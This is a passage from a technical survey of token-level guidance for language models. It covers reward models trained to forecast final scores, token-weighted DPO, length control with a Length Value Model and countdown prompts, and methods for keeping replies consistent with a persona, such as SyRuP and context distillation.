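| Best possible ending | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

At λ = 1, three of the four scores come close to exact guidance. GenARM matches it, but only because this base model gives every ending the same probability. At λ = 10, the same three scores make the model avoid B far too strongly, because they multiply a fixed gap by λ. The best-ending score makes the model avoid B too weakly. It gives both openings the same score because either can still lead to a correct string, so at high λ the model writes BAA about half the time, as it would with a mask.

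### Training every token to predict the final score

Nikulkov proposes a repair that keeps the usual architecture and data. Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM) adds two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss, both of which push the score at each token toward the final score that the model should expect from there:

- Lookahead: the sum over all unfinished prefixes of (prefix score − final score)²
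- Smoothness: the sum over all unfinished prefixes of (prefix score − score one token later)²

The lookahead term works like CD-FUDGE, and the smoothness term resembles CD-Q. With ideal training, either term makes each prefix's score equal the average final score of the responses that begin with that prefix.

TCRM differs from those two methods in two ways. Its target is the reward model's own final score, so the model learns to judge finished responses and to forecast that judgement at the same time. Its forecast also reflects how the responses in the training data continue, whoever wrote them.

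As in CD-Q, the training software holds the later score fixed, in both terms. Otherwise, the smoothness term would push each score to the midpoint between the previous score and the expected next one, which is not a forecast of the final score. Nikulkov also says that fixing the target protects accuracy on finished responses, but in the paper's test of the lookahead term, final accuracy was usually slightly higher when the target was not fixed.

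Nikulkov used about 80,000 preference pairs, keeping a tenth for testing and training the models on the rest. The table shows how often each type of reward model identified the preferred response when given only the first half of each response and when given the full responses. The log-ratio models get their scores from DPO training.

| Starting model | Standard: half, whole | Log-ratio: half, whole | TCRM: half, whole |
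|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52.3%, 86.5% | 75.3%, 79.8% | 57.6%, 86.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0%, 90.3% | 77.8%, 83.0% | 74.3%, 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1%, 92.6% | 79.8%, 84.4% | 84.7%, 92.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.1%, 93.5% | 78.3%, 82.6% | 88.9%, 93.6% |

For the largest model, accuracy at the midpoint rose from 60.1% to 88.9% with no drop in accuracy on complete responses. The smallest model in the table gained only five points. Log-ratio scores were more accurate at the midpoint on some of the smaller models, but they reduced accuracy on complete responses by 7 to 11 points.

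Most of TCRM's improvement seems to come from the lookahead term. With Llama 3.1 8B, midpoint accuracy reached 77.9% with the lookahead term alone and 61.1% with the smoothness term alone, each at the weight used in the full method. Too much weight on either term lowered accuracy on complete responses, in the worst case to 73%.

The results also depend on the data. When Nikulkov trained and tested Llama 3.1 8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, TCRM was right 66.1% of the time at the midpoint and 72.5% at the end. The better response is evidently easier to recognise in the 80,000-pair dataset, even from the first half alone. In all these tests, the two responses in each pair were written separately, so they may differ in many ways by the midpoint. Guidance requires comparing prefixes that differ by a single token, which is harder.

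### Finding the token that went wrong

Nikulkov illustrates the token scores with a request for the first ten Fibonacci numbers. One response gives 10 where the sequence should have 8. A standard reward model's scores jump up and down throughout. TCRM's score drops sharply at the wrong number, then partly recovers as the later numbers turn out to be correct. Another response gives 11 correct numbers instead of the requested ten, and the score falls when the model continues past the tenth.

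A drop in the score doesn't always mean that a token is bad. When the question is "What is the capital of Italy?" and the response begins "It is", the score falls and then rises sharply at "Rome". The reward model rates the direct answer higher, so "It is" lowers the forecast even though it contains no mistake.

ProcessBench, a benchmark of maths solutions, tests more systematically whether scores can locate errors. The model must find the first wrong step in each solution or recognise that every step is correct. Nikulkov trained a version of TCRM on maths solutions labelled only by whether the final answer was right, then looked for steps where the score worsened. This model's average F1 score, which combines accuracy on flawed and correct solutions, was 44.9 out of 100, compared with 43.2 for the best log-ratio model trained on the same data.

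A model trained on labels for individual steps scored 78.3. It is nine times larger, but size explains little of the gap, since a 7-billion-parameter version scored 73.5. Labels on final answers can show that a solution failed but not where, and TCRM recovers only part of that missing information. Training data also matter a lot. A version of TCRM trained on general preference pairs scored only 23.7.

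### One model for rewards and values

PPO normally uses a separate value model to predict the reward model's scores, but TCRM can serve as both. Nikulkov used one frozen TCRM model for both while training Llama 3.1 8B, which reduced peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%. Rewards measured by a different reward model were about as high as with ordinary PPO, and the KL divergence from the starting model was 26% lower.

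A standard value model takes 20 to 30 training steps to become accurate, and the language model learns from poor forecasts in the meantime. TCRM's forecasts are useful from the first step. They rely on responses continuing as they do in the preference data, which becomes less true as training changes the language model, but the frozen version still performed well.

Nikulkov also tried adding a small trainable component to TCRM to predict values. Gemini 3 Pro judged the resulting language model against one trained with ordinary PPO, using 1,000 prompts. The TCRM-trained model won 33.7% of the comparisons and the other won 34.3%, with ties or inconsistent verdicts in the rest. TCRM therefore let training use fewer resources here but did not improve the responses.

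### How close the scores are to true forecasts

Nikulkov also tested whether TCRM's scores are expected final scores. If they are, the error should shrink as the response grows, and it did. The error didn't reach zero just before the end, because the response could still have continued, and the end token often changes the score considerably.

In a true forecast, the change from the current score to the final one should also be uncorrelated with the current score. Otherwise the model could improve its forecast by adjusting for the correlation. TCRM failed this stricter test because the correlation was positive. High prefix scores tended to be followed by even higher final scores, and low prefix scores by even lower ones. The prefix scores are too moderate, and Nikulkov concludes that the model doesn't fully use the information in the prefix.

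In guidance, overcautious scores would make the gaps between candidates too small. A developer could compensate with a larger λ if every score were too cautious by the same factor, but a single λ can't correct errors that vary from one prefix to another. Nikulkov used the scores to rank responses, find mistakes and train a language model, but didn't test them for steering a frozen model token by token.

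### Token rewards in preference training

Token rewards can also improve DPO itself. Standard DPO gives every token's log-ratio the same weight, even though a preferred response may contain a bad sentence and a rejected one may contain a good sentence. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) change the weights in *TGDPO*. They first train a model with ordinary DPO and use its log-ratios as token rewards. Then they train again with these weights:

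- In the preferred response: 1 + α × token reward
- In the rejected response: 1 − α × token reward

With α at 0.5, a token with a reward of 0.4 gets a weight of 1.2 in a preferred response and 0.8 in a rejected one. Training therefore raises the probability of good tokens more strongly in preferred responses and lowers it less strongly in rejected ones. It still raises the probability of a bad token in a preferred response, but less strongly.

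For Llama3-8B-Instruct, this raised the win rate against GPT-4 models from 41.7% to 43.9% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 30.4% to 34.3% on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks of general requests. The token rewards didn't have to come from a strong model. When Zhu and colleagues took them from a DPO model that won only 34.8% of the time on AlpacaEval 2, the new model still reached 42.8%. This suggests that the benchmark results are a poor measure of how accurate the individual token rewards are.

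## Can a length limit be enforced token by token?

Software can enforce a maximum length by stopping the model at the limit, but the answer may then break off mid-sentence or lack its conclusion. To finish in time, the model has to start leaving things out well before the limit, and a score on each token can help it do so. Length is the easiest whole-response instruction to score because software can measure it exactly with little computation. But guidance in a single pass still misses exact length targets by a wide margin.

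### A free label at every token

Software can label the training data for a length scorer by counting tokens, whereas someone has to decide which texts are formal before a formality scorer can be trained. If a sampled response is 300 tokens long, 299 tokens remained after the first token, 298 after the second, and so on, so every position has an exact label. FUDGE, by contrast, gives every prefix of a text the same label.

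Having the count doesn't make a model finish its response, though. The most direct way to shorten responses is to add a constant to the end token's logit at every step. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (2026) shows that with greedy decoding, a positive constant leaves the earlier tokens unchanged, so the result is the same text cut off sooner. The cut comes where the end token was already fairly likely, which may well be the end of a sentence, but the response loses anything the model would have written after that point.

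### At most, at least and exactly

Software can guarantee "at most 100 words" by stopping the model at the hundredth word, and "at least 100 words" by blocking the end token until then. "Exactly 100 words" is harder to meet with sensible text, because the text has to reach a natural end at the hundredth word.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBench*, tested 26 models on all three kinds of instruction, with targets from 16 to 8,192 words (or characters, in Chinese). A response within an upper or lower limit scores 100. For exact targets, the score is:

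- 100 × exp(−5 × shortfall) if the response is too short
- 100 × exp(−2 × excess) if it is too long

The shortfall and excess are measured as fractions of the target, so a response that is 10% short scores 61 and one that is 10% long scores 82. Excess lowers the score less because a user can delete it. Of the 26 models, 19 scored above 90 on upper limits, but 23 scored below 60 on exact targets. OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest on exact targets, with 75.4.

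Newer models still often miss exact word counts. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Claude Opus 4.8 complied 82% of the time and GPT-5.5, with its reasoning turned off, 63%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied 58% of the time, but it always complied when any length from 8 to 12 words was acceptable. Across eleven models, rewording "Answer using exactly N words" as "Avoid using any number of words other than N" lowered compliance from 50% to 29%.

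Some current models reliably follow an upper limit given only in the prompt, but others don't. In *MA-Bench*, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) asked models for military planning briefs of up to 3,000 words and warned that they would discard anything beyond that. GPT-6 Astra kept all 50 of its briefs under the limit, averaging 2,333 words, compared with 7,084 when there was no limit. Claude Opus 5 exceeded the limit in 27 of 30 briefs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash exceeded it in all 30, averaging 5,239 words.

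### How the Length Value Model works

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, trained a prefix scorer to estimate how much of a response is still to come. Each remaining token carries a penalty of 1 − γ, where γ (gamma) is a number slightly below 1. Penalties further in the future count for less, since each token of delay multiplies them by γ. Added together, they give the return:

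return = −(1 − γ) × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = −(1 − γ^remaining)

The sum has one term for each remaining token. With γ = 0.99, the return is −0.10 when 10 tokens remain, −0.63 when 100 remain and −0.99996 when 1,000 remain. The return is lower when more tokens remain, but never below −1. This limit is convenient for training because response lengths can range from a few tokens to more than 32,000. In the paper's tests, a scorer trained on returns predicted length more accurately than one trained on the raw count or its logarithm.

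However, very long remainders become hard to tell apart. Zhang and colleagues therefore choose γ so that 99% of the responses in their data have a return above −0.99. They use 0.997 for Qwen2.5 models, where the return reaches −0.99 at about 1,530 tokens, and 0.9998 for Qwen3 models, where it does so at about 23,000.

The scorer is a second language model with a small added network called a value head. At each token, the value head turns the model's internal state into a number between −1 and 0. Zhang and colleagues trained the scorer on about two million prompts on maths, code and general requests, with up to 16 sampled responses each. The target for each prefix is the actual return in the response it came from, much as in CD-FUDGE. They also tried targets that rely partly on the scorer's own later predictions, as in CD-Q, but these worked less well. Mudgal and colleagues, by contrast, had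 found that CD-Q predicted reply length with less noise.

To guide the base model, the software takes a shortlist of its most likely next tokens and predicts the value after each one. It then picks a token by one of three rules:

- **At most:** the token with the highest value, which should lead to the earliest ending.
- **At least:** the token with the lowest value.
- **Exactly:** the token whose value is closest to −(1 − γ^n), where *n* is the number of tokens left before the target.

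Suppose a response must have exactly 100 tokens and the model has written 60. With γ = 0.997, the 40 remaining tokens correspond to a value of −0.11. If the predicted value is −0.26 after "Another" (about 100 more tokens) and −0.11 after "So" (about 39 more), the software picks "So".

The first two rules don't use the limit. The "at most" rule pushes the model to end as early as possible whether the limit is 50 tokens or 1,000, and the limit appears only in the prompt. A one-line reply to a request for an essay would still score 100.

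### Results on LIFEBench-token

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on LIFEBench-token, their version of the benchmark that counts tokens instead of words. It has 360 instances in English and Chinese, with targets from 32 to 1,024 tokens. The table shows some of the results for a single response, with the commercial models in their reasoning modes where the paper tested those separately:

| Model | Average deviation from exact target | Exact score | "At most" score | "At least" score |
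|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 131% | 47.8 | 72.7 | 98.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87% | 53.2 | 67.4 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 91% | 49.3 | 70.7 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 71% | 30.9 | 98.5 | 89.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, guided | 44% | 64.8 | 96.1 | 99.5 |

Guidance more than doubled the small model's exact score, lifting it above the scores of all the commercial models tested (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview). But the comparison favours the guided model, because its software counts tokens exactly, while the commercial models had only a prompt and had to estimate how their text splits into tokens. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B is much better at counting words than tokens, and also better at keeping to word limits than to token limits.

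Revision can correct many of the remaining errors. In LCG, the model receives its previous draft along with the number of tokens to add or remove, and the software accepts or rejects each new draft based on its length and quality. Eight rounds of LCG gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct an exact score of 71.3 and an average deviation of 14%. When the Length Value Model guided every draft, the score rose to 83.6 and the deviation fell to 6%. Two guided rounds scored 73.8, which is higher than the score for eight unguided rounds.

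A longer shortlist also helps. The exact score was 29.3 with one candidate, which leaves guidance no choice to make, 56.5 with two, 56.1 with eight, 63.5 with 15 and 72.1 with 128. The average deviation fell from 100% to 19% over the same range, but it is less stable than the score. With 15 candidates, it was 26.5% in this experiment and 44% in the main one, although the scores were almost the same. A few very long responses could explain the difference.

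The selection rules don't use the base model's probabilities once the shortlist is made. A longer shortlist therefore lets in less natural tokens, and these scores would not reflect any harm this does to the writing.

### Shorter answers that are still correct

For maths problems, Zhang and colleagues used a gentler form of guidance that keeps the base model's probabilities. It follows the general recipe, using the predicted value as the score and a guidance strength to control how much the software favours shorter responses.

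On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct got about 63% right with guidance when its responses averaged around 200 tokens. Cutting off unguided responses to reach the same average left only about 6% right. This is a weak baseline, because a solution that stops before its answer counts as wrong. Zhang and colleagues also ran fairer comparisons on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in which the alternative was either a prompt that stated a token budget or a constant added to the end token's logit:

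| Problems | Alternative | Accuracy of alternative | Accuracy with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Budget in prompt | 81.0% (198 tokens) | 86.3% (192 tokens) |
| GSM8K | Budget in prompt | 86.9% (211 tokens) | 87.9% (207 tokens) |
| MATH-500 | Budget in prompt | 39.7% (333 tokens) | 47.5% (317 tokens) |
| MATH-500 | Budget in prompt | 48.6% (412 tokens) | 50.8% (397 tokens) |
| MATH-500 | Constant on end token | 28.6% (307 tokens) | 45.6% (306 tokens) |

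The last row is the best evidence that guidance does more than stop the model early. Both methods produced responses of about the same average length, but the guided ones were right 17 percentage points more often. The guided model must have reached its answers in fewer tokens.

Shortening responses can still reduce accuracy. On the AIME 2025 competition problems, guidance cut the average response of a larger Qwen3 model from 6,595 tokens to 5,611, and accuracy fell from 60% to 54%. A version of the model trained with a length penalty scored 51% at a similar length.

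Guidance also slows down generation. With a 1.5-billion-parameter scorer and a 7-billion-parameter base model, a response took 4.55 times as long as without guidance. Running the scorer only on the 19.5% of steps where the base model wasn't already fairly sure of the next token reduced this to 1.90 times.

### The averaging trap

The Length Value Model predicts an average return, which can't be converted into an average length. Suppose γ is 0.99 and a response is equally likely to end after 10 more tokens or after 1,000. The two returns are −0.096 and −0.99996, so the value is −0.548. Solving −(1 − 0.99^n) = −0.548 for *n* gives about 79 tokens, but the true average is 505.

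Zhang and colleagues prove that the converted figure is always too low unless the remaining length is certain, because the return flattens out as the length grows. Going from 10 remaining tokens to 100 lowers the return by 0.54, but going from 100 to 1,000 lowers it by only 0.37, so very long endings have too little influence on the average.

This can mislead the selection rules. If exactly 79 tokens are left before the target, this prefix appears to be a perfect match, although neither ending is close to 79 tokens long. The "at most" rule can also go wrong. Suppose the response may have at most 100 more tokens, and another candidate is certain to lead to exactly 100. That candidate has a value of −0.634, so the rule favors this prefix instead, even though it breaks the limit half the time if the base model writes the rest. The choice does less harm if a later token decides between the short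 and long endings, because guidance can then pick the short one.

Enforcing a length limit with Bayes' rule requires the chance that the response will end in time, which a single average length doesn't provide. This probably matters in practice because response lengths vary so much. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) sampled 100 responses to each of 1,000 real chat prompts and found heavy-tailed lengths, meaning that a few responses were far longer than the rest. It therefore predicts a distribution of lengths for each prompt. *Robust Length Prediction* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) does the same in one version of its method and predicts the median in another. Both papers aim to help servers schedule requests, but a distribution updated at every token would also give the chance of finishing within a limit.

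The trap also affects the interpretation of the Length Value Model's accuracy. From the prompt alone, its largest version predicted length with an average error of 9.8% for maths, 14.9% for code and 17.1% for general instructions. But Zhang and colleagues calculated the correct length by averaging the returns of 64 responses and converting that average into a length, so a prediction of 79 would count as perfect in the example above.

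They also predicted the lengths of individual maths responses, which is harder. The average error was 27% from the prompt and 15% from partial responses. The methods in *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* (2026), which use the base model's internal states, had errors of 33% and 27%.

### Length estimates inside the base model

Before the base model generates the first token, its internal state already contains information about the length of the response. In *How Much is Left?*, a simple predictor that uses only the state at the end of the prompt estimated length better than guessing the median did on all three models tested, with up to seven datasets for each.

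Much of its 42-token average error on Llama-3.1-8B's maths solutions was unavoidable, because responses to the same prompt vary in length. Across ten sampled responses per prompt, a response differed from the median length of the other nine by 35 tokens on average. A predictor that used only the prompt's length and wording achieved about half of the improvement over guessing, so some of the information is in the prompt itself. *LARFT* (2026), which trains models to follow length instructions, found that the final length could be predicted from the state at the first generated token, but only from about the tenth layer onward.

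The estimate changes as the model writes. In Qwen3-4B's maths solutions, it rose by an average of 73 tokens when the model wrote "Wait", but barely changed at comparable positions elsewhere. The Length Value Model also associates "wait", "think" and "try" with longer responses, and "therefore" and "clearly" with shorter ones.

*How Much is Left?* also tried changing the internal state directly. Without this change, Llama-3.1-8B's maths solutions averaged 227 tokens. Pushing the state along the direction the predictor had learned gave averages from 155 to 283. This doesn't prove that the model normally uses the estimate to decide when to stop. The experiment also didn't test whether the answers stayed correct, or whether a random direction would have had a similar effect.

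### Countdowns, position encodings and the end token

Models miscount more as their text grows, and a visible countdown can solve this without a scorer. In *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, Xie and Lee (2025) prompted models to write a numbered marker before every word, counting down from the target to zero, and software then removed the markers. On passages of 1 to 1,000 words, GPT-4.1 hit the exact length 94% of the time, compared with 2% when the prompt only stated the target. Its exact score on the original LIFEBench rose from 62.9 to 85.9.

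The countdown made GPT-4.1's writing worse. In a test with more varied instructions, the average rating another model gave its answers fell from 4.8 to 4.1. When GPT-4.1 wrote a free draft first and then a countdown version, the rating rose to 5.3, but the share of answers with the exact length fell from 75% to 67%. *Plan-and-Write* (2025) also separates the tasks, having the model count words while it writes and polish the text afterwards.

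Countdowns don't work for every model. OpenAI's o4-mini sometimes refused or stopped after a few markers. When Zhang and colleagues adapted the method to count tokens, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 28.8 on LIFEBench-token, slightly below the 30.9 it scored with an ordinary prompt.

Other methods build the countdown into the model. A language model normally receives each token's position in the text. Zhang and colleagues' length-difference positional encoding adds the model's distance from the target length, and fine-tuning then trains the model to end coherently near that target. Another method, Hansel, trains the model to output hidden markers at intervals to keep track of the remaining length. Both methods require changing the base model's weights, but the Length Value Model does not.

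Training can also change how readily a model stops. *Controlling Summarization Length Through EOS Token Weighting* (2025) gives the end token extra weight in the training loss, so the model learns not to run past the point where a summary should end. Too much weight makes the summaries shorter and shorter, and may make them worse.

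## Can a persona be kept consistent token by token?

Token-level guidance can make individual replies fit a persona better, but there is little evidence that it keeps a character consistent through a long conversation. Persona fit is harder to measure than word count because people often disagree about whether a reply is in character. The simplest token score for a persona is how much more likely a token becomes when the persona is in the prompt, which can be calculated without a trained scorer.

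### Style, facts and character

The style of the ship's cook in 1850 shows in almost every sentence, so a scorer can judge it from a short prefix. Keeping the Japanese chatbot's language simple with FUDGE was a similar task.

Whether a factual statement is a mistake can depend on earlier replies. Suppose the cook says in one reply that he is 40, in a later one that he first went to sea at 15, and in a third that he has been at sea for 30 years. Any two of these statements can be true together, but all three can't. A scorer that compares replies in pairs would miss the mistake, while one that takes in the whole conversation could catch it at "30", where "25" would have been consistent.

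Character is even harder to keep consistent. Suppose the prompt describes the cook as a gloomy man who seldom jokes. Each joke is acceptable when the model writes it, because even a gloomy man jokes occasionally. But if 19 of his 20 replies are jokes, the replies as a whole don't fit the persona.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSPD*, measured how much each part of a persona depends on the prompt. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct play 50 characters, mostly from fiction and drama, in conversations of ten turns. The model received either a profile of about 2,000 tokens or a 100-token summary with little more than the character's name and core personality. GPT-5.1 rated the replies from 0 to 100:

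| Part of the persona | Full profile | Short summary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 85.3 | 80.1 | 5.2 |
| Personality | 78.6 | 65.8 | 12.8 |
| Style | 76.2 | 57.9 | 18.3 |
| History | 68.5 | 42.8 | 25.7 |
| Knowledge | 72.4 | 43.9 | 28.5 |

A model can predict roughly how a ship's cook would talk, but not the name of his first ship. Guidance can't supply a fact that is in neither the prompt nor the model.

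### Measuring drift

Models often move away from a persona gradually, which researchers call persona drift. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a study in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. Drift also affects an AI assistant's default personality. *ContextEcho* (2026) put 25 test questions to 23 models at 12 points in a long programming session. Average drift varied widely between models, from −0.15 to 0.83 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

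Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, used a judge model to measure consistency in three ways:

- **Prompt-to-line:** the share of replies that fit the persona in the prompt.
- **Line-to-line:** the share of replies that contradict no earlier reply, checked one pair at a time.
- **Question and answer:** how often answers inferred from the conversation so far match answers taken from the persona.

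In open-ended conversations, Llama-8B-Instruct's lines almost never contradicted one another (0.99 on line-to-line consistency) but often contradicted its persona (0.62 on prompt-to-line consistency).

Questions can reveal a change that no single line shows. Abdulhai and colleagues give the example of a patient with social anxiety who becomes enthusiastic about large gatherings. These question-and-answer checks are the best suited to detecting gradual change, but they were the least reliable in open-ended conversations, where the judge model agreed with people on only 50% of them, compared with 94% of the line-to-line checks.

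*SPASM* (2026) avoids using a judge by repeating questions such as "What motivates you at this stage of your life?" during the conversation. It converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how far that list is from the first answer's list. This detects change but doesn't show whether the change was out of character.

### With and without the instruction

Software can run the same model twice on the same text, once with the persona in the prompt and once without it. The score for a token is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

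score = log P(token | text so far, persona) − log P(token | text so far)

(Preference tuning gives a similar log-ratio, but there the two versions of the model have different weights.)

Suppose that one coherent probability model covers both the persona instruction and the text. There are then two ways to calculate the probability that the instruction was in the prompt and a particular token comes next:

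P(persona | text) × P(token | text, persona) = P(token | text) × P(persona | text plus token)

Rearranging and taking logarithms gives:

score = log P(persona | text plus token) − log P(persona | text)

The score is therefore how much the next token changes the log-probability that the instruction was in the prompt, given the text so far. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, prove this for any extra information in the prompt. The result is the same Bayes' rule for the next token, with "the instruction was in the prompt" as the attribute.

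Here is an example in which the chance that the prompt contained the cook persona starts at 10%:

| Next word | Probability with persona | Probability without | Score | Chance of persona afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "galley" | 8% | 1% | +2.08 | 80% |
| "kitchen" | 1% | 4% | −1.39 | 2.5% |
| "the" | 30% | 30% | 0 | 10% |
| All other words | 61% | 65% | −0.06 | 9.4% |

Over a whole response, the intermediate terms cancel, so the token scores add up to:

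log P(persona | whole response) − log P(persona | prompt)

*Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) derives the same kind of sum. The token scores add up to a measure of how strongly the complete response indicates the persona.

This total can show when the gloomy cook jokes too often. Suppose the model jokes in 20% of its replies with the persona and 40% without it. Each reply with a joke then lowers the total by 0.69, and each serious reply raises it by 0.29. Twenty replies score +1.8 if four contain jokes and −12.9 if 19 do.

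However, the signal may fade just when it is needed. Language models tend to continue patterns in the text, so after ten jokes both versions may give another joke a high probability. If both give it 90%, it receives no penalty.

The total also has a ceiling, because a probability can't exceed 1. In the table's example, a response can score at most 2.30, and "galley" accounts for 2.08 of that. Once the text has clearly established the persona, further nautical words add almost nothing.

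Most of the signal comes from a minority of tokens. Xu and colleagues compared next-token probabilities under the full profile with those under the short summary, and the KL divergence exceeded 1 at 23% of positions. These were mostly places for specialist terms, facts about the character and marks of style.

### Why a chat model may not fit the derivation

In a coherent model, the probabilities without the persona are an average over every instruction the prompt might have contained, with more weight on those that fit the text so far. Nothing in a chat model's training enforces this relationship. Without a system prompt, the model usually writes as its default assistant, not as a mixture of cooks, pirates and assistants. If "galley" had a probability of 8% with the persona and 0.001% without it, the persona's initial probability in a coherent model could be at most 1 in 8,000. A second word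 with the same ratio would lower that limit to 1 in 64 million.

Shen and colleagues tested the assumption on 100 multiple-choice questions. They told the model that each of the four options in turn was correct, then checked whether its answer probabilities without being told were a weighted average of the four results. Qwen3-8B passed on every question and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on 80%. But the test is easy to pass, because a model told that the answer is B almost always writes B, so almost any set of answer probabilities is a weighted average of the four results. The test also covers only one position in the response.

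*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) found that, in coin-toss experiments, models mostly behaved like coherent predictors over short sequences but deviated significantly over longer ones.

A developer with a fixed list of personas can calculate the average directly. *UpSkill* (2026), a method for training a model to produce varied responses, does this for a fixed set of conditions. It weights every condition equally at each token, which makes each score coherent on its own. But the scores would add up to the correct total only if the weights changed as the text made some conditions more likely than others.

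Even a coherent score only compares the text with what the model usually writes when given the instruction, so it doesn't measure whether the response will succeed. If the model usually drops the persona by turn 30, dropping it will lower the score only slightly.

This gap can be wide in maths. In *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored solutions from gpt-oss-20b by comparing token probabilities under a helpful explanation and a misleading one. On competition problems, a correct solution outscored an incorrect one 50.5% of the time, no better than chance. Training with these token scores gave accuracies of 24% to 34%, compared with 64% for training on final answers alone. On biology questions, where a different model received the correct answer as its extra information, the scores separated right from wrong 81% to 92% of the time, and training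 improved accuracy. The score would need a similar check before anyone relied on it for personas.

### Amplifying the difference

Guidance can exaggerate the effect of the instruction by multiplying the score. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2023) applied this method, which came from image generation, to language models. It uses the following formula, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1:

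log guided probability = log probability without the instruction + γ × score

At γ = 1, this is ordinary prompting. Higher values push the model further in the direction the instruction already pushes it. In the cook example, "galley" has a probability of 8% at γ = 1, 42% at γ = 2 and 86% at γ = 3. The model could easily turn the cook into a caricature who mentions the galley in every sentence.

Amplification also favours rare tokens, because the score depends on ratios. *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives an example where extra information raises a correct token from 95% to 98% and a wrong one from 1% to 1.2%. The correct token scores 0.03 and the wrong one 0.18. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) applies the method to system prompts with an added plausibility threshold.

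The comparison prompt determines what guidance amplifies. Comparing a full persona with no persona strengthens the whole persona. Safety training makes models less likely to portray some traits, such as a villain's goals, so *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) removes only a character's immoral traits from the comparison prompt. Guidance then strengthens mainly those traits.

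### SyRuP

*SyRuP* (Kim, Kang and Kim, 2026) steers a frozen model to follow its system prompt, which may specify a persona, a style or other requirements. It combines the amplified difference with a learned reward for each token.

The learned part, a small network called a reward head, uses the base model's internal states. At each step, it picks out the parts of the system prompt most relevant to the text so far, then scores all the candidate tokens. Kim and colleagues trained it on about 65,000 pairs of responses, each pair answering the same request. One response followed the given system prompt, and the other followed a different one. A response's reward was the average of its token scores, and training applied the Bradley-Terry loss to these averages. As with other reward models, this training doesn't force the score of an unfinished response to predict how the response will end.

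The second part is the difference between the base model's logits with the real system prompt and with a neutral one. At each step, the software takes the base model's ten most likely tokens and picks the one with the highest total:

base logit + 0.05 × learned reward + 2 × difference

Adding twice the difference to a model that already has the system prompt is equivalent to γ = 3.

The main test was Multifaceted-Bench, a set of 921 requests with system prompts that describe a person's preferences in areas such as style and expected background knowledge. GPT-4o mini rated each response from 1 to 5, using criteria written for that system prompt. OPAD is an earlier method that uses only a with-and-without difference:

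| Base model | Prompt alone | Best of four | OPAD | GenARM | SyRuP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 3.25 | 3.60 | 3.51 | 3.74 | 3.95 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.81 | 3.92 | 3.95 | 4.08 | 4.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.91 | 4.04 | 4.11 | 4.18 | 4.32 |
| Qwen3 14B | 4.36 | – | 4.45 | 4.46 | 4.52 |

SyRuP had the highest average on every model, but its improvement over prompting fell from 0.70 points on the smallest model to 0.16 on the largest. It might add little to a much stronger model that already follows its system prompt well.

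On the smallest model, the learned reward alone scored 3.43 and the difference alone scored 3.68, so the signal that needs no training contributed more. The two signals ranked candidate tokens almost independently, which may explain why they worked better together. Raising the learned reward's weight from 0.05 to 0.5 lowered the score to about 2.2, well below prompting alone. SyRuP took 2.18 times as long per token as the base model, mostly because the difference requires a second run of the model, while the learned reward alone added only 4%.

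Kim and colleagues also rated the responses by criteria written for other people's system prompts. SyRuP's lead over prompting fell from 0.70 to 0.46, so about two-thirds of it remained. If SyRuP only improved the fit to the intended prompt, most of the lead should have disappeared. Some criteria may overlap between prompts, but much of the gain is probably a general improvement in the responses.

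The results on other benchmarks were mixed. On IFEval, which checks rules such as a ban on commas, SyRuP's differences from GenARM were within the margin of error on all three models tested. In IHEval conversations where the user's instructions conflict with the system prompt, the smallest model followed the system prompt 25% of the time with SyRuP, 10% with GenARM and 6% with prompting alone.

A Chinese benchmark called SysBench comes closest to testing consistency over a conversation. On it, SyRuP raised the smallest model's success rate on individual instances from 12.4% to 14.8%, but the model's score for unbroken runs of successful turns fell from 6.8% to 4.4%. Better individual replies did not make this model more consistent across a conversation, though both scores are low and the model is very small.

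There is little direct evidence on whether the score of a half-finished conversation predicts how well the full conversation will fit a persona. The SyRuP experiments rated finished responses. Rollouts could provide that evidence, as they can for other scorers.

### Training the persona into the model

A developer can also use the with-and-without difference to train a model, so that it behaves as if the instruction were in its prompt. This is called context distillation. The version in Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, has four steps:

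1. The model being trained, called the student, writes a response without the instruction.
2. A second model, the teacher, has the instruction in its prompt and calculates next-token probabilities at every position in that response.
3. The software measures the KL divergence between the student's probabilities and the teacher's at each position.
4. Training changes the student's weights to reduce the average divergence.

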